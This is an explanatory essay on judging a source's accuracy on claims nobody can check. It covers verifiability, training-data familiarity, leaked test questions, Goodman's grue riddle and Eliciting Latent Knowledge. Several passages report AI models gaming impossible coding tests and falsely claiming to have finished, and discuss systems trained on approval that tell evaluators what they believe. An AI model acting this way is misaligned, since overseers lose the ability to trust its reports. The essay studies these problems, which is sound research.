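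Suppose the second history is true and the source is right on 80% of the checked specialist claims but only 60% of the unchecked ones. Someone who knew which claims were right, and guessed "checked" for those and "unchecked" for the rest, would classify 80% of the checked claims and 40% of the unchecked ones correctly. That is a score of 60%, barely outside the range that chance could produce. A classifier that had only the text would almost certainly do worse, so the checked claims would pass as a fair sample and the estimate for the 800 would still be 14 points too high.

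## How checkability goes with difficulty, domain and familiarity

Reweighting can only use features that somebody has recorded. The ones worth recording affect both whether anyone can check a claim and whether the source gets it right. The features that most often do both are the claim's difficulty, its field and, if the source is an AI model, how familiar the model is with the claim.

### Easy or hard to produce, easy or hard to check

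Checking an answer can take much more or much less effort than producing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (Jason Wei, 2025) gives examples of both. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. A new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes a moment to invent and years to test. Sometimes the two efforts are about equal, as with a data-processing program that a reviewer can only check by working through all of it.

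| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to produce | The sum of two small numbers | A new diet |
| Hard to produce | A solved sudoku | A long data-processing program |

People mostly check claims of the kinds on the left. Some of those are easy to get right and some are hard, so a record on easily checked claims does not necessarily overstate a source's accuracy on unchecked ones. A source may well do better on its unchecked claims if they are mostly simple facts that are tedious to look up and its checked claims are mostly solutions to puzzles.

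But there are two reasons to expect the opposite. One is that a source can run the check itself before answering. Suppose an AI system solves a certain kind of puzzle on 10% of its attempts. If it can test each attempt and discard the failures, it has a 96% chance of finding a right answer within 30 independent attempts. If it can't test them, it submits its first attempt and is right 10% of the time. Wei's example of this method is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem, scores them automatically and builds on the best.

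The other reason is that people and machines learn from checks. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while a historian may never find out why a king changed his mind. Wei proposes a "verifier's law" for AI, which holds that the ease of training a system to do a task depends on how verifiable the task is. Training works best when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a checker can judge a solution in seconds and many at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked and not just passed or failed. On this view, AI learns easily checked tasks first.

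Wei's main evidence is that AI has done well on most benchmarks so far, and most benchmarks are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also points out, benchmarks that are hard to verify struggle to become popular, so we have few scores for hard-to-verify tasks. The argument about training is more convincing, since a system can't learn much from a signal that nobody can supply.

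Checkability also changes with preparation. An answer to a competition maths problem is trivial to check with the answer key, and a program is much easier to check once somebody has written good tests for it. So whether a claim is checkable may depend less on the claim than on whether anyone has already worked out the answer. This matters a great deal when the source is a model that may have been trained on the answer key.

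### Fields with agreed tests and fields without

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines a crisp task as one with clear criteria for success, where experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a mathematical result is an example. A fuzzy task, such as working out the implications of a research paper, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

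Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although few could write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They were able to correct the error because hypotheses in physics are comparatively easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues think such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify with much confidence. A judge who counts claims as right because experts accept them should therefore trust the count more in fields where hypotheses are easier to test.

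Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a different division, based on what someone would need to know to settle the answer. In fully verifiable tasks, such as arithmetic, the question fixes the answer. In ideally verifiable tasks, the answer depends on facts that the question leaves out but that someone could supply, as when further tests would settle a medical diagnosis. In unverifiable tasks, such as creative writing, part of what makes an answer good is taste, and no further information would settle it. Majumdar measures the limit on a model's performance by

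R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

the share of the uncertainty about the right output Y that the input X removes. If four answers were equally likely to be right and the question rules out two of them, it removes one of two bits of uncertainty, and R* is a half.

This division helps sort the 800 unchecked claims. The count should exclude claims that are purely matters of taste, because they have no accuracy to estimate. It should include claims that remain unchecked only because a fact is missing, even if nobody can obtain that fact for now.

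Majumdar also compared the best scores that language models had reached on various benchmarks. Where progress on a maths benchmark had stalled, the top score was nearly perfect. Most writing benchmarks had stalled well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but disagreement among graders could also limit writing scores, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

Some claims stay unchecked because checking them is dangerous. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute describes a trade-off between how safe a test is and how direct its feedback is. Someone can test a trading program on imaginary money and then on a little real money, which gives more direct feedback at a modest cost. But it isn't safe to release a very powerful AI system to find out whether it is under control. The safer tests are less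 direct, like testing a drug in a petri dish.

Claims can be hard to check because the check takes a lot of time or money, because it is dangerous, or because experts can't agree on what would count as one. The post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares lumping all such cases together to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. The reason a claim is hard to check can affect how accurate the source is. If the check only takes a lot of time or money, the source may have learned to make that kind of claim well from checks other people have done, but in a field where no check exists, nobody has ever been able to correct the source.

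### Familiarity

The easiest way to check a claim is to look it up, which works only if somebody has written the answer down. Much of what people have written publicly is in the training data of language models, and models tend to answer best the questions whose answers appear there often. The claims that someone can settle by looking them up are therefore disproportionately familiar ones, meaning claims that the model has met, often or in close variants, in its training data. The model's success rate on those claims is much weaker evidence of its accuracy on claims that nobody has written about.

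Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on a model's errors about arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern predicts, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text contains ten statements of birthdays: four of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for three obscure people. Three of the ten statements, or 30%, are about someone who appears only once. Alan Turing found that this share is a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone who has not yet appeared. The model can only guess such a person's birthday, and a guess is right one time in 365. If the model makes statements about new people as often as real text does, about 30% of its statements will be wrong.

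For N training statements, a share *s* of which concern facts that appear exactly once, the theorem is that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text made up of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. If the text has a billion statements of birthdays and 20% of them are about people who appear only once, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a well-calibrated model must be wrong at least 19% of the time. With ten million statements the minimum is about 15%, and with only ten the third term is so large that the theorem gives no minimum.

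The errors come from facts the model never saw, and the number of facts it saw only once indicates how many of those there are. So the limit applies to questions that come up as often as they do in the training text. The error rate could be much higher on a set of questions mainly about obscure people.

The theorem applies only to base models, which have only learned to imitate text. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", which makes δ large and removes the limit. The theorem also gives no limit for true-or-false questions, where E is 1 and the second term alone is 200%. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), found no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly or on systematic matters such as arithmetic, where a rule gives the answer. According to *Innovation* (2026), one version of that paper's result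 becomes uninformative when the training text is large enough compared with the number of possible statements missing from it.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations with very simple language models. As the share of facts seen once rose from zero to 100%, the share of false statements rose almost linearly from about zero to about 50%. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training text, made the models less well calibrated and in some cases halved their false statements, as expected from the δ in the theorem.

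### How much familiarity matters in current models

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a fact rises with the number of training documents that support it, and Mallen and colleagues found that models at the time were unreliable on less popular facts. People usually took these results to mean that models had no room to store rare facts.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) shows that storing facts is no longer the main problem for the largest models. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each fact in two ways. A model had *encoded* a fact if it could supply the fact when given the text that originally preceded it. A model could *directly recall* a fact if it answered four questions about it, two of them in reverse, without intermediate reasoning. The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed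 fifth of the pages with those from the least-viewed fifth. The figures below are for Google's Gemini-3-Pro.

| | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts directly recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The model had stored nearly all the rare facts but often failed to retrieve them. Letting it reason first narrowed the gap from about 21 points to 12.5, so a judge should keep separate records for a model used with and without reasoning.

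Even this study covers fairly familiar facts. They all came from Wikipedia, and the researchers discarded any that they couldn't turn into clear questions with a single answer. More than half of the 5,000 candidates were dropped along the way. The unchecked claims in a typical record are likely to be less familiar to the model than the study's "rare" facts.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 facts of varying obscurity. Li sorted the questions into levels by which models could answer them, so the fall in scores from one level to the next is partly built in. Comparisons with outside measures of obscurity are better evidence. Across 78 questions about things with an English Wikipedia page, the share of models that knew the answer had a correlation of 0.77 with the log of the page's views. Among 345 computer scientists, models on average recognised 7% of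 those with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with 10,000 or more.

Li's results also show that a model can be familiar with a subject without being familiar with a particular fact about it. For the most prominent institutions and places, models got names right 73% of the time and founding years 47% of the time. For the most obscure, they got 30% of names and 26% of years right. Texts that mention a famous bridge nearly always give its name but seldom the year it opened. A judge who sorts claims only by the fame of their subject would group names and years together and overestimate accuracy on the years.

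Some evidence points the other way. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested what models know about 600 entities, grouped by popularity, measured by the number of statements about each in the database Wikidata. It reported precision, the share of a model's statements that were right, and recall, the share of the known facts that the model produced. As entities became more popular, the recall of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 34% to 47%, but its precision fell from 69% to 62%. Both rose for DeepSeek V3.2, with precision going from 37% to 48%, and neither changed much for Llama 4 Scout.

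Precision is the success rate on the claims a source chose to make, which is what a track record measures. A likely explanation for GPT-5.4's result is that it makes more claims about popular subjects, including some it is less sure of, and sticks to safer claims about obscure ones. If so, familiarity still makes a model better at answering a given question, but the model's choice of what to claim can hide or reverse the effect. A judge should therefore measure how accuracy varies with familiarity for the particular model and how it is being used, instead of assuming that unfamiliar claims are less accurate.

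A model can also do well on familiar subjects by using familiarity as a substitute for knowledge. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of an open model, OLMo-2. Countries with larger areas tend to be mentioned more (the correlation is 0.62 on log scales), so a model asked which of two countries is larger can often be right by naming the one that appeared more often in its training text. That rule would wrongly put France ahead of Kazakhstan, which is about five times the size.

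Giving a model a search tool does not fully solve the problem. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that the systems that retrieve documents for models also have trouble with rare entities, so the model may get no help with the claims where it needs it most.

### Leaked test questions

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data, is an extreme case of familiarity. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the model can answer 60% of questions like these when they are new to it. If 50 of them have leaked and it answers 96% of those, its score is (90 + 48)/200, or 69%. In general the score is

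a + c(b − a)

where a is the accuracy on new questions, b the accuracy on leaked ones and c the share that leaked. A better model that answers 65% of new questions, and has seen none of the test, would rank below this one.

Public tests with published answer keys are easy to check but especially likely to leak into training data. Discussions, translations and lightly reworded copies of a question can compromise a test as much as the original can, and a model that can browse the web may find the answers during the test. Entire subjects can also be too familiar to a model. Li left out questions about machine-learning researchers because their work is so common in training data that including them would make a model seem to know more facts in general than it does.

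Leaked questions need different treatment from claims that are merely familiar. If a model is 90% accurate on well-documented drugs, that accuracy reflects real knowledge and is a fair guide to its other claims about such drugs. A correct answer to a leaked question shows only that the model remembers that question. Unchecked claims have no published answers to remember, so no weighting would make leaked questions representative of them. The judge should remove leaked questions from the record.

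A tester can check for leaks by changing the names and numbers in a question so that the right answer changes too. A model that still gives the old answer has probably memorised it. A drop in score alone is weaker evidence, because the new version may be harder.

### Training against checkers and reviewers

Familiarity comes from what a model has read. Training also makes checkable claims more accurate through feedback. After learning to imitate text, a model is rewarded for good answers in further training, and the reward is most reliable when a program can test them. On other tasks, people or other models often set the reward by judging whether an answer looks good.

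Bowkis and colleagues argue that training against human reviewers leaves the errors that the reviewers miss. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 claims wrong, and reviewers would notice 150 of these errors. Training then removes nine tenths of those 150 and none of the other 50.

| | Errors reviewers notice | Errors reviewers miss | Reviewers' success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
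| Before training | 150 | 50 | 85% | 80% |
| After training | 15 | 50 | 98.5% | 93.5% |

The model has become much more accurate, but reviewers now see fewer than a quarter of its errors, down from three quarters before training. Someone who reads the reviewers' record would expect 15 errors per thousand claims when there are 65. The result is worse if training also teaches the model to make its remaining errors look convincing, which moves some of them from the first column to the second.

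A reviewer's approval is poor evidence about a model trained on the approval of similar reviewers, because the reviewer is no longer fully independent of the model. A test that played no part in training, such as an experiment, is much better evidence.

Current models show signs of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. The developers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt attributes such behaviour mainly to how training grades tasks that are hard to check. This is plausible, but it is Greenblatt's expectation, not the result of an experiment that varied the grading.

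Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although Anthropic's research on supervising AI focused on them for much of 2025. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels don't benefit from reasoning. If that is right, the fuzzy tasks that people can grade are unlike the ones they most want done, and a good record on the first kind would be a poor guide to the second.

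The size of the gap in skill between verifiable and open-ended tasks is uncertain, because nobody has a fully trustworthy score for open-ended work. The gap could also narrow. Some researchers hope that training on a broader set of verifiable tasks will produce skill that carries over to the rest, and models already write well, even though writing is hard to verify. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge ordinary writing reliably, so models could have learned it directly from feedback. Success on tasks with good feedback therefore can't settle how far skill generalises.

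### Computer-checked proofs

Models can be right about things they have not already seen. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in Understanding AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. No training data contained this proof, because nobody had one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other results from 2026 to which AI models contributed, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra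 and a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids that breaks down in finite time.

These results show that a claim can be checkable without being familiar. Most claims are easiest to check by looking them up, but a computer can check a proof that is new to everyone. The theorem about facts seen once doesn't apply here, because mathematical truths follow from rules and are not arbitrary.

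Uzunoglu and colleagues asked how a model could make discoveries at all. If every unseen statement were equally likely to be true, as Kalai and Vempala assumed, a model would have almost no chance of hitting on a true one. They assume instead that the training data make some unseen statements plausible without settling them. If each of these has a probability between α and β of being true, then the model's expected ratio of true to false statements among them lies between

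α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

With α = 10% and β = 50%, between one in ten and half of a model's statements would be true. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once. Having more of these facts raises the limit on errors, but it also seems to help models find new truths.

Something therefore has to separate the true statements from the false, and Lean does this for proofs. It rejects every failed attempt, so the proofs that pass are all correct, whether the model succeeded on half its attempts or one in a million. A perfect record of computer-checked proofs is excellent evidence for those theorems and for the model's ability to find proofs, but little evidence of how often the model is right when nothing filters its output. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false mathematical proofs,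 which are errors in the same field as the checked proofs, among the mistakes advanced models have made.

Proof checking works only for claims that people can state formally, such as those about mathematics or programs with a complete specification. It can't establish someone's birthday or that two drugs are dangerous in combination. Even in mathematics, if a model adds that its approach will probably solve another problem, Lean has not checked that remark.

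### Measuring familiarity

To correct for familiarity, a judge has to measure it for unchecked claims as well as checked ones. If the training data are public, the judge can count mentions in them. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* counts mentions of each entity under all its names, such as "U.S.A." and "United States", and also counts how often two entities appear together. The second count is the useful one for the drug claim, because both drugs may be common in the training data while texts that mention them together are rare.

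Automatic tools can help with the naming problem. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) used a program that links phrases in a text to Wikipedia entries, and counted each entity and each of its names separately. It dropped entities with a count of zero, since the program may simply have missed them. That is reasonable for studying memorisation, but a judge should keep claims about these entities in a separate group, because they include the least familiar ones.

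Counting the documents that state the fact itself is better still. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted the training documents that contain the answer to a question and used a language model to confirm each match. A small open model was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones, though a still smaller model showed no such pattern. For an unchecked claim, nobody knows the right answer, so the judge can only count documents that support the answer the source gave. A count of zero may then mean that the claim is unfamiliar or that it is false.

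Word counts are cruder but take much less computation. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes looking up every run of one to five words from a prompt in a training corpus and averaging the counts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) uses 10 billion words and word fragments of web text per language, ignores the 200 most common words and scores each text by the frequency of its rarest remaining word. This method needs only a table of word counts and works as a rough proxy for models whose training data are secret, but it would miss the drug claim if both names were common. Wikipedia page views are another proxy for closed models. In Li's data, they were a better predictor of what models knew than the number of languages with an article.

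Suppose the example source is a language model, and a judge uses such a count to split the model's specialist claims into two groups, choosing the cutoff before looking at which claims were right.

| Specialist claims | Checked and right | Success rate | Unchecked | Expected right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 27 of 30 | 90% | 140 | 126 |
| Unfamiliar | 5 of 10 | 50% | 420 | 210 |
| Total | 32 of 40 | 80% | 560 | 336 |

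The estimate for the 560 unchecked specialist claims falls from 80% to 60%, and the estimate for all 800 unchecked claims falls from 84.5% to 70.5%. The earlier assumption that right specialist claims were about 2.5 times as likely as wrong ones to get checked gave the same figures. Here the checkers settled 18% of the familiar claims and 2% of the unfamiliar ones, and the familiar ones were more often right, so right claims were checked more often even though the checkers had no preference for them. Once the judge has recorded familiarity, the truth values are missing at random and the ordinary correction works, provided that the checked claims in each row are typical of that row.

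The new estimate depends heavily on ten checked claims about unfamiliar specialist topics, of which the model got five right. The 95% range for its accuracy on such claims is about 23% to 77%, and one more success would raise the expected number of right claims by 42. Another ten checks on routine claims would hardly change the estimate, so money for further checks would be better spent on unfamiliar specialist claims, even though each will probably cost more to settle.

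## Which pattern in the checked record to project

Checking ten more unfamiliar specialist claims would narrow the range for such claims, but checkers can only pick ones that somebody is able to settle. The source may behave differently where nobody can catch its mistakes, and the record can't show this because it contains only claims that somebody could check. More than one pattern therefore fits the record, and the judge has to decide which one to extend to the other claims. Philosophers have studied this problem for eighty years through a puzzle about emeralds.

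### Goodman's new riddle of induction

The philosopher Nelson Goodman noticed that observed cases support some generalisations and not others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but the fact that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is. Both inferences go from "this A is B" to "every A is B", so their form can't explain why only the first is good.

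To show how hard it is to say what does, Goodman invented the word "grue". Pick a future date *t*. A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and because the examination took place before *t*, it has been grue as well. Yet someone who concludes that all emeralds are green expects an emerald first examined after *t* to be green, and someone who concludes that all emeralds are grue expects it to be blue. (No emerald has to change colour. The late ones would have been blue all along.)

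We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition contains a date. Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Goodman called predicates such as "green" projectible, meaning that observed cases give us reason to extend them to unobserved ones. The riddle is to say what makes a predicate projectible.

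### Two hypotheses about one record

Suppose that nobody can check the 800 unchecked claims and that they are no harder than the 200 checked ones. On the *truth hypothesis*, the source is right 92% of the time whether or not anyone can check. On the *persuasion hypothesis*, it is right 92% of the time on claims people can check, but on the rest it says whatever people would find convincing, which is right half the time.

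We can call a claim "passable" if people can check it and it is right, or if they can't check it and it is convincing. All 184 right claims in the record are also passable, just as all the green emeralds observed so far are also grue.

Bayes' rule says how much the record should change the odds between the hypotheses. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the results. Both give the 184 right and 16 wrong results the probability 0.92¹⁸⁴ × 0.08¹⁶, so the ratio is exactly 1. Someone who thought the truth hypothesis nine times as probable before any checks should think so after 200 checks, and after 20,000. The expected accuracy on the 800 unchecked claims is then

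0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 50% = 87.8%,

or about 702 right claims instead of 736. Other starting odds give other answers.

| Odds for the truth hypothesis | Expected accuracy on the 800 | Expected right |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 91.6% | 733 |
| 9 to 1 | 87.8% | 702 |
| 3 to 1 | 81.5% | 652 |
| 1 to 1 | 71.0% | 568 |

The average of 702 is a very unlikely number of correct claims. At odds of 9 to 1, there is a 90% chance that the number is near 736 and a 10% chance that it is near 400. The 10% chance matters more than the average to anyone for whom 400 wrong claims would be a disaster.

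The damage also depends on how good people are at judging claims they can't check. If convincing answers were right 85% of the time, the expected accuracy at 9 to 1 would be 91.3%, and it would hardly matter which hypothesis was true.

Molenberghs and colleagues showed that more than one account always fits an incomplete record. There is little reason to believe most of the alternatives, but the persuasion hypothesis deserves attention because ordinary incentives can make a source fit it. Consultants, politicians and AI models are all rewarded for answers that people approve of, and people can't penalize mistakes they don't notice.

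### Entrenched words and natural kinds

Goodman's own solution was to look at which words people have used in past predictions. "Green" is well entrenched because people have projected it many times, and "grue" is not, so "all emeralds are green" overrides "all emeralds are grue". Goodman calls a hypothesis projectible if it has support, no counterexamples and some unexamined cases, and if better entrenched hypotheses override every hypothesis that conflicts with it.

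By the same rule, "right" beats "passable", which nobody had used before this section. But we can state the persuasion hypothesis without that word, as "the source says whatever its audience will accept". Where the audience can check, it accepts only right answers, so a source that aims at acceptance has to aim at being right there. This is a single pattern across all 1,000 claims, and people have made this sort of prediction about flatterers and salesmen for as long as they have called anyone honest. Neither hypothesis overrides the other. Goodman called conflicting hypotheses "nonprojectible" when both have support and neither is better entrenched. Entrenchment rules out silly rivals, such as a source that is right only on claims made before next Tuesday, but it doesn't rule out the persuasion hypothesis.

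In *Natural Kinds* (1969), W. V. Quine answered that green emeralds form a kind and grue ones don't. People group things by an inborn sense of similarity, which science later refines. Quine thought natural selection had shaped that sense, because creatures that kept expecting the wrong things tended to die before reproducing.

Right answers don't obviously form a kind, since a correct birthday and a correct theorem have little in common apart from being correct. Ways of reaching answers, such as looking up a date in a register or working through a calculation, are better candidates. So it helps the judge to find out how the source arrives at its claims. If it uses the same register for the 800 as for the 200, that favours the truth hypothesis. If all anyone knows is that the source produces answers people like, Quine's idea doesn't help, since pleasing an audience is also a way of reaching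 answers. The appeal to natural selection is weak here as well, because selection could correct our sense of similarity only where wrong expectations had consequences, and those are mostly matters that somebody could check.

### Would the answers have been right without a check?

Frank Jackson argues in *Grue* (1975) that observed cases support a conclusion about unobserved ones only if the observed cases would have had the property even if nobody had observed them. A green emerald would have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue, because an unexamined green thing isn't grue. The condition also explains why a diner who has seen only red lobsters can't infer that lobsters in the sea are red. The ones the diner saw were red only because someone had cooked them.

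The source's record meets Jackson's condition if the 184 right answers would still have been right had nobody been able to check them. Under the truth hypothesis, nearly all would have been. Under the persuasion hypothesis, the source would have given convincing answers instead, and only about half would have been right. So nobody can tell whether the record meets the condition without first having a view about which hypothesis is true.

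Critics have made the same complaint about emeralds. Someone who projects "grue" can insist that an observed emerald would have been blue had nobody observed it, and Adina Roskies argued that replies to this person beg the question. Warren (2021) disagrees in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*. On Warren's view, our belief that looking at an emerald doesn't change its colour comes from physics and optics developed for other reasons, and it is fair to use that knowledge when somebody introduces a new word. Christopher Dorst objected more radically that speakers who use "grue" may count different possible situations as similar to the actual one. Warren replies that such speakers no longer mean what we mean by "would", so the disagreement has become verbal.

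Warren's reply to Roskies seems right about emeralds, and it also shows that a judge needs background knowledge about a source. A judge has plenty about astronomers, who use the same equations to predict next year's eclipse and the one in 2130, with no separate method for dates beyond anyone's lifetime. A judge has less about a consultant whose clients renew the contract when they enjoy the report. For an AI model trained on people's approval, the background knowledge is a reason not to project its checked accuracy onto unchecked claims, since, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, such training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest.

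Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003), connects the riddle to a familiar worry in science, that the way scientists collect a sample may produce the pattern they find in it. On his account it is enough that claims like Jackson's are true, whether or not anyone knows them. With a source, the worry is that checkability produces the accuracy found in the checked claims. Scientists test a factor like this by varying it while holding other things fixed. One could lead the source to believe that nobody will check certain claims, then check them. This would expose a source that is accurate only when it expects to be checked. It would not expose one whose accuracy depends on the kind of claim, because the claims in the experiment would still be of a kind that people can check.

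### Drawing emeralds at random

Bayesians attribute the difference between green and grue entirely to their prior probabilities, since both hypotheses fit the observations equally well. But a low prior for grue may be just prejudice. In *Random Emeralds*, Neth tries to derive it from something less arbitrary.

Suppose someone draws *n* emeralds at random, in an order independent of which ones are green. The emeralds are then exchangeable with respect to green, so all sequences with the same number of green emeralds are equally probable. If all the emeralds are grue, the first *k* are green and the rest are blue. This is one of C(n, k) sequences with *k* green emeralds, so its prior probability is at most 1/C(n, k). If *k* is 5, the limit is 1 in 252 for ten emeralds, 1 in 15,504 for twenty and about 1 in 2.1 million for fifty. "All emeralds are green" has no such limit, because only one sequence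 has all *n* emeralds green.

Neth shows that random drawing doesn't support treating emeralds as exchangeable with respect to grue, so a speaker of the grue language can't run the argument in reverse. Suppose two emeralds are drawn perfectly at random, with the switch after the first, and someone thinks there is a 60% chance that both are blue and a 40% chance that both are green. Two green emeralds count as grue then bleen, and two blue ones as bleen then grue. Exchangeability with respect to grue would make these two sequences equally probable, but their probabilities are 40% and 60%.

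Brian Skyrms and Sandy Zabell have stressed that people always judge things exchangeable under some description, and the laws of probability still don't determine which one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that one could instead start with exchangeable beliefs about sequences of grue things. Neth agrees that the laws allow this, but thinks that doing so would require believing in a strange link between the colours of emeralds and the order of a random draw.

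The argument against the persuasion hypothesis would be very strong if the 200 claims had been chosen by lottery and checkers had settled every one. Suppose 184 of them were right, but only 400 of the other 800 were. A random 200 of those 1,000 claims would include about 117 right ones on average, and 184 is more than ten standard deviations above that. But checkers cannot settle a claim that nobody can check, however it is chosen. Neth's argument also requires that whether a claim is right be independent of whether it is observed, which the persuasion hypothesis denies. Neth sees nothing paradoxical about being unsure what comes next when that independence fails, as when a shady broker chooses which emeralds to show you while selling bets on the next one's colour, or when green emeralds are lighter and so lie nearer the surface of a dig. A judge with 800 uncheckable claims is in the digger's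 position, because whether a claim can be checked may be related to whether it is right.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the problem its machine-learning form in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the people would see nothing wrong, but the system might detect that the diamond was gone. The developers want to be able to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, so they train it on questions whose answers they are sure of.

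That training could produce a "direct translator", which reports what the system's internal model of the vault contains, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person looking at the camera feed would conclude and says that. The two give the same answers in every training case. They differ only when the people are wrong, and the developers can't knowingly include such cases. The direct translator corresponds to the truth hypothesis, except that the internal model it reports may be wrong.

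### An impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this. They model the world as a network of variables that cause one another. The developers can't directly observe some of these variables, called latent, and so can't use them to reward the system. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the system considers most probable. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes is honest but not truthful.

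Encouragingly, one of their results is that if a system is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers would then reward honesty. But an evaluator can only reward answers it believes are correct. Friedl and colleagues call a system that says what the evaluator believes an *evaluation simulator*, since the evaluator need not be human.

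Their main theorem has four conditions:

1. In training, the system gets its reward for matching the evaluator's best guess.
2. That guess is never mistaken in the training conditions.
3. It is mistaken in at least one set of conditions outside training.
4. The training method is *indifferent* between all systems that perform optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

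Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

The proof compares two goals, giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the evaluator's answer. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same behaviour is optimal for both. A system that understands the world perfectly and pursues the evaluator's answer everywhere therefore performs optimally in training, and an indifferent method may produce it. Outside training, it gives wrong answers whenever the evaluator would. In one of their examples, a system learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the system may have learned to predict the engineer, and the difference will appear only with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

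A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, every system that performs optimally is dishonest, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than telling the truth. Random mistakes need not have this effect. The theorem holds for almost all environments of a restricted type, in which the system makes a single decision that affects nothing except its reward.

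Several assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. The system and the developers have the same list of variables, so the system has no concepts that people lack. Questions are unambiguous and concern only the values of variables. The evaluator reasons from a correct picture of the world, an assumption that Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic. An impossibility result is stronger if it holds even under these assumptions.

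The assumption of indifference, that a method may produce any system that does well in training, works in the other direction, and most of the conclusion depends on it. If a bad system does well in training, the method may produce that system. In the abstract, Friedl and colleagues say more broadly that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour yields an honest system with certainty. The theorem supports that as a statement about what developers can guarantee, but real training methods tend to produce some systems rather than others that perform equally well, often the simpler ones. If reporting its own beliefs is simpler for a system than modelling an evaluator, which nobody has shown, training may usually produce honesty.

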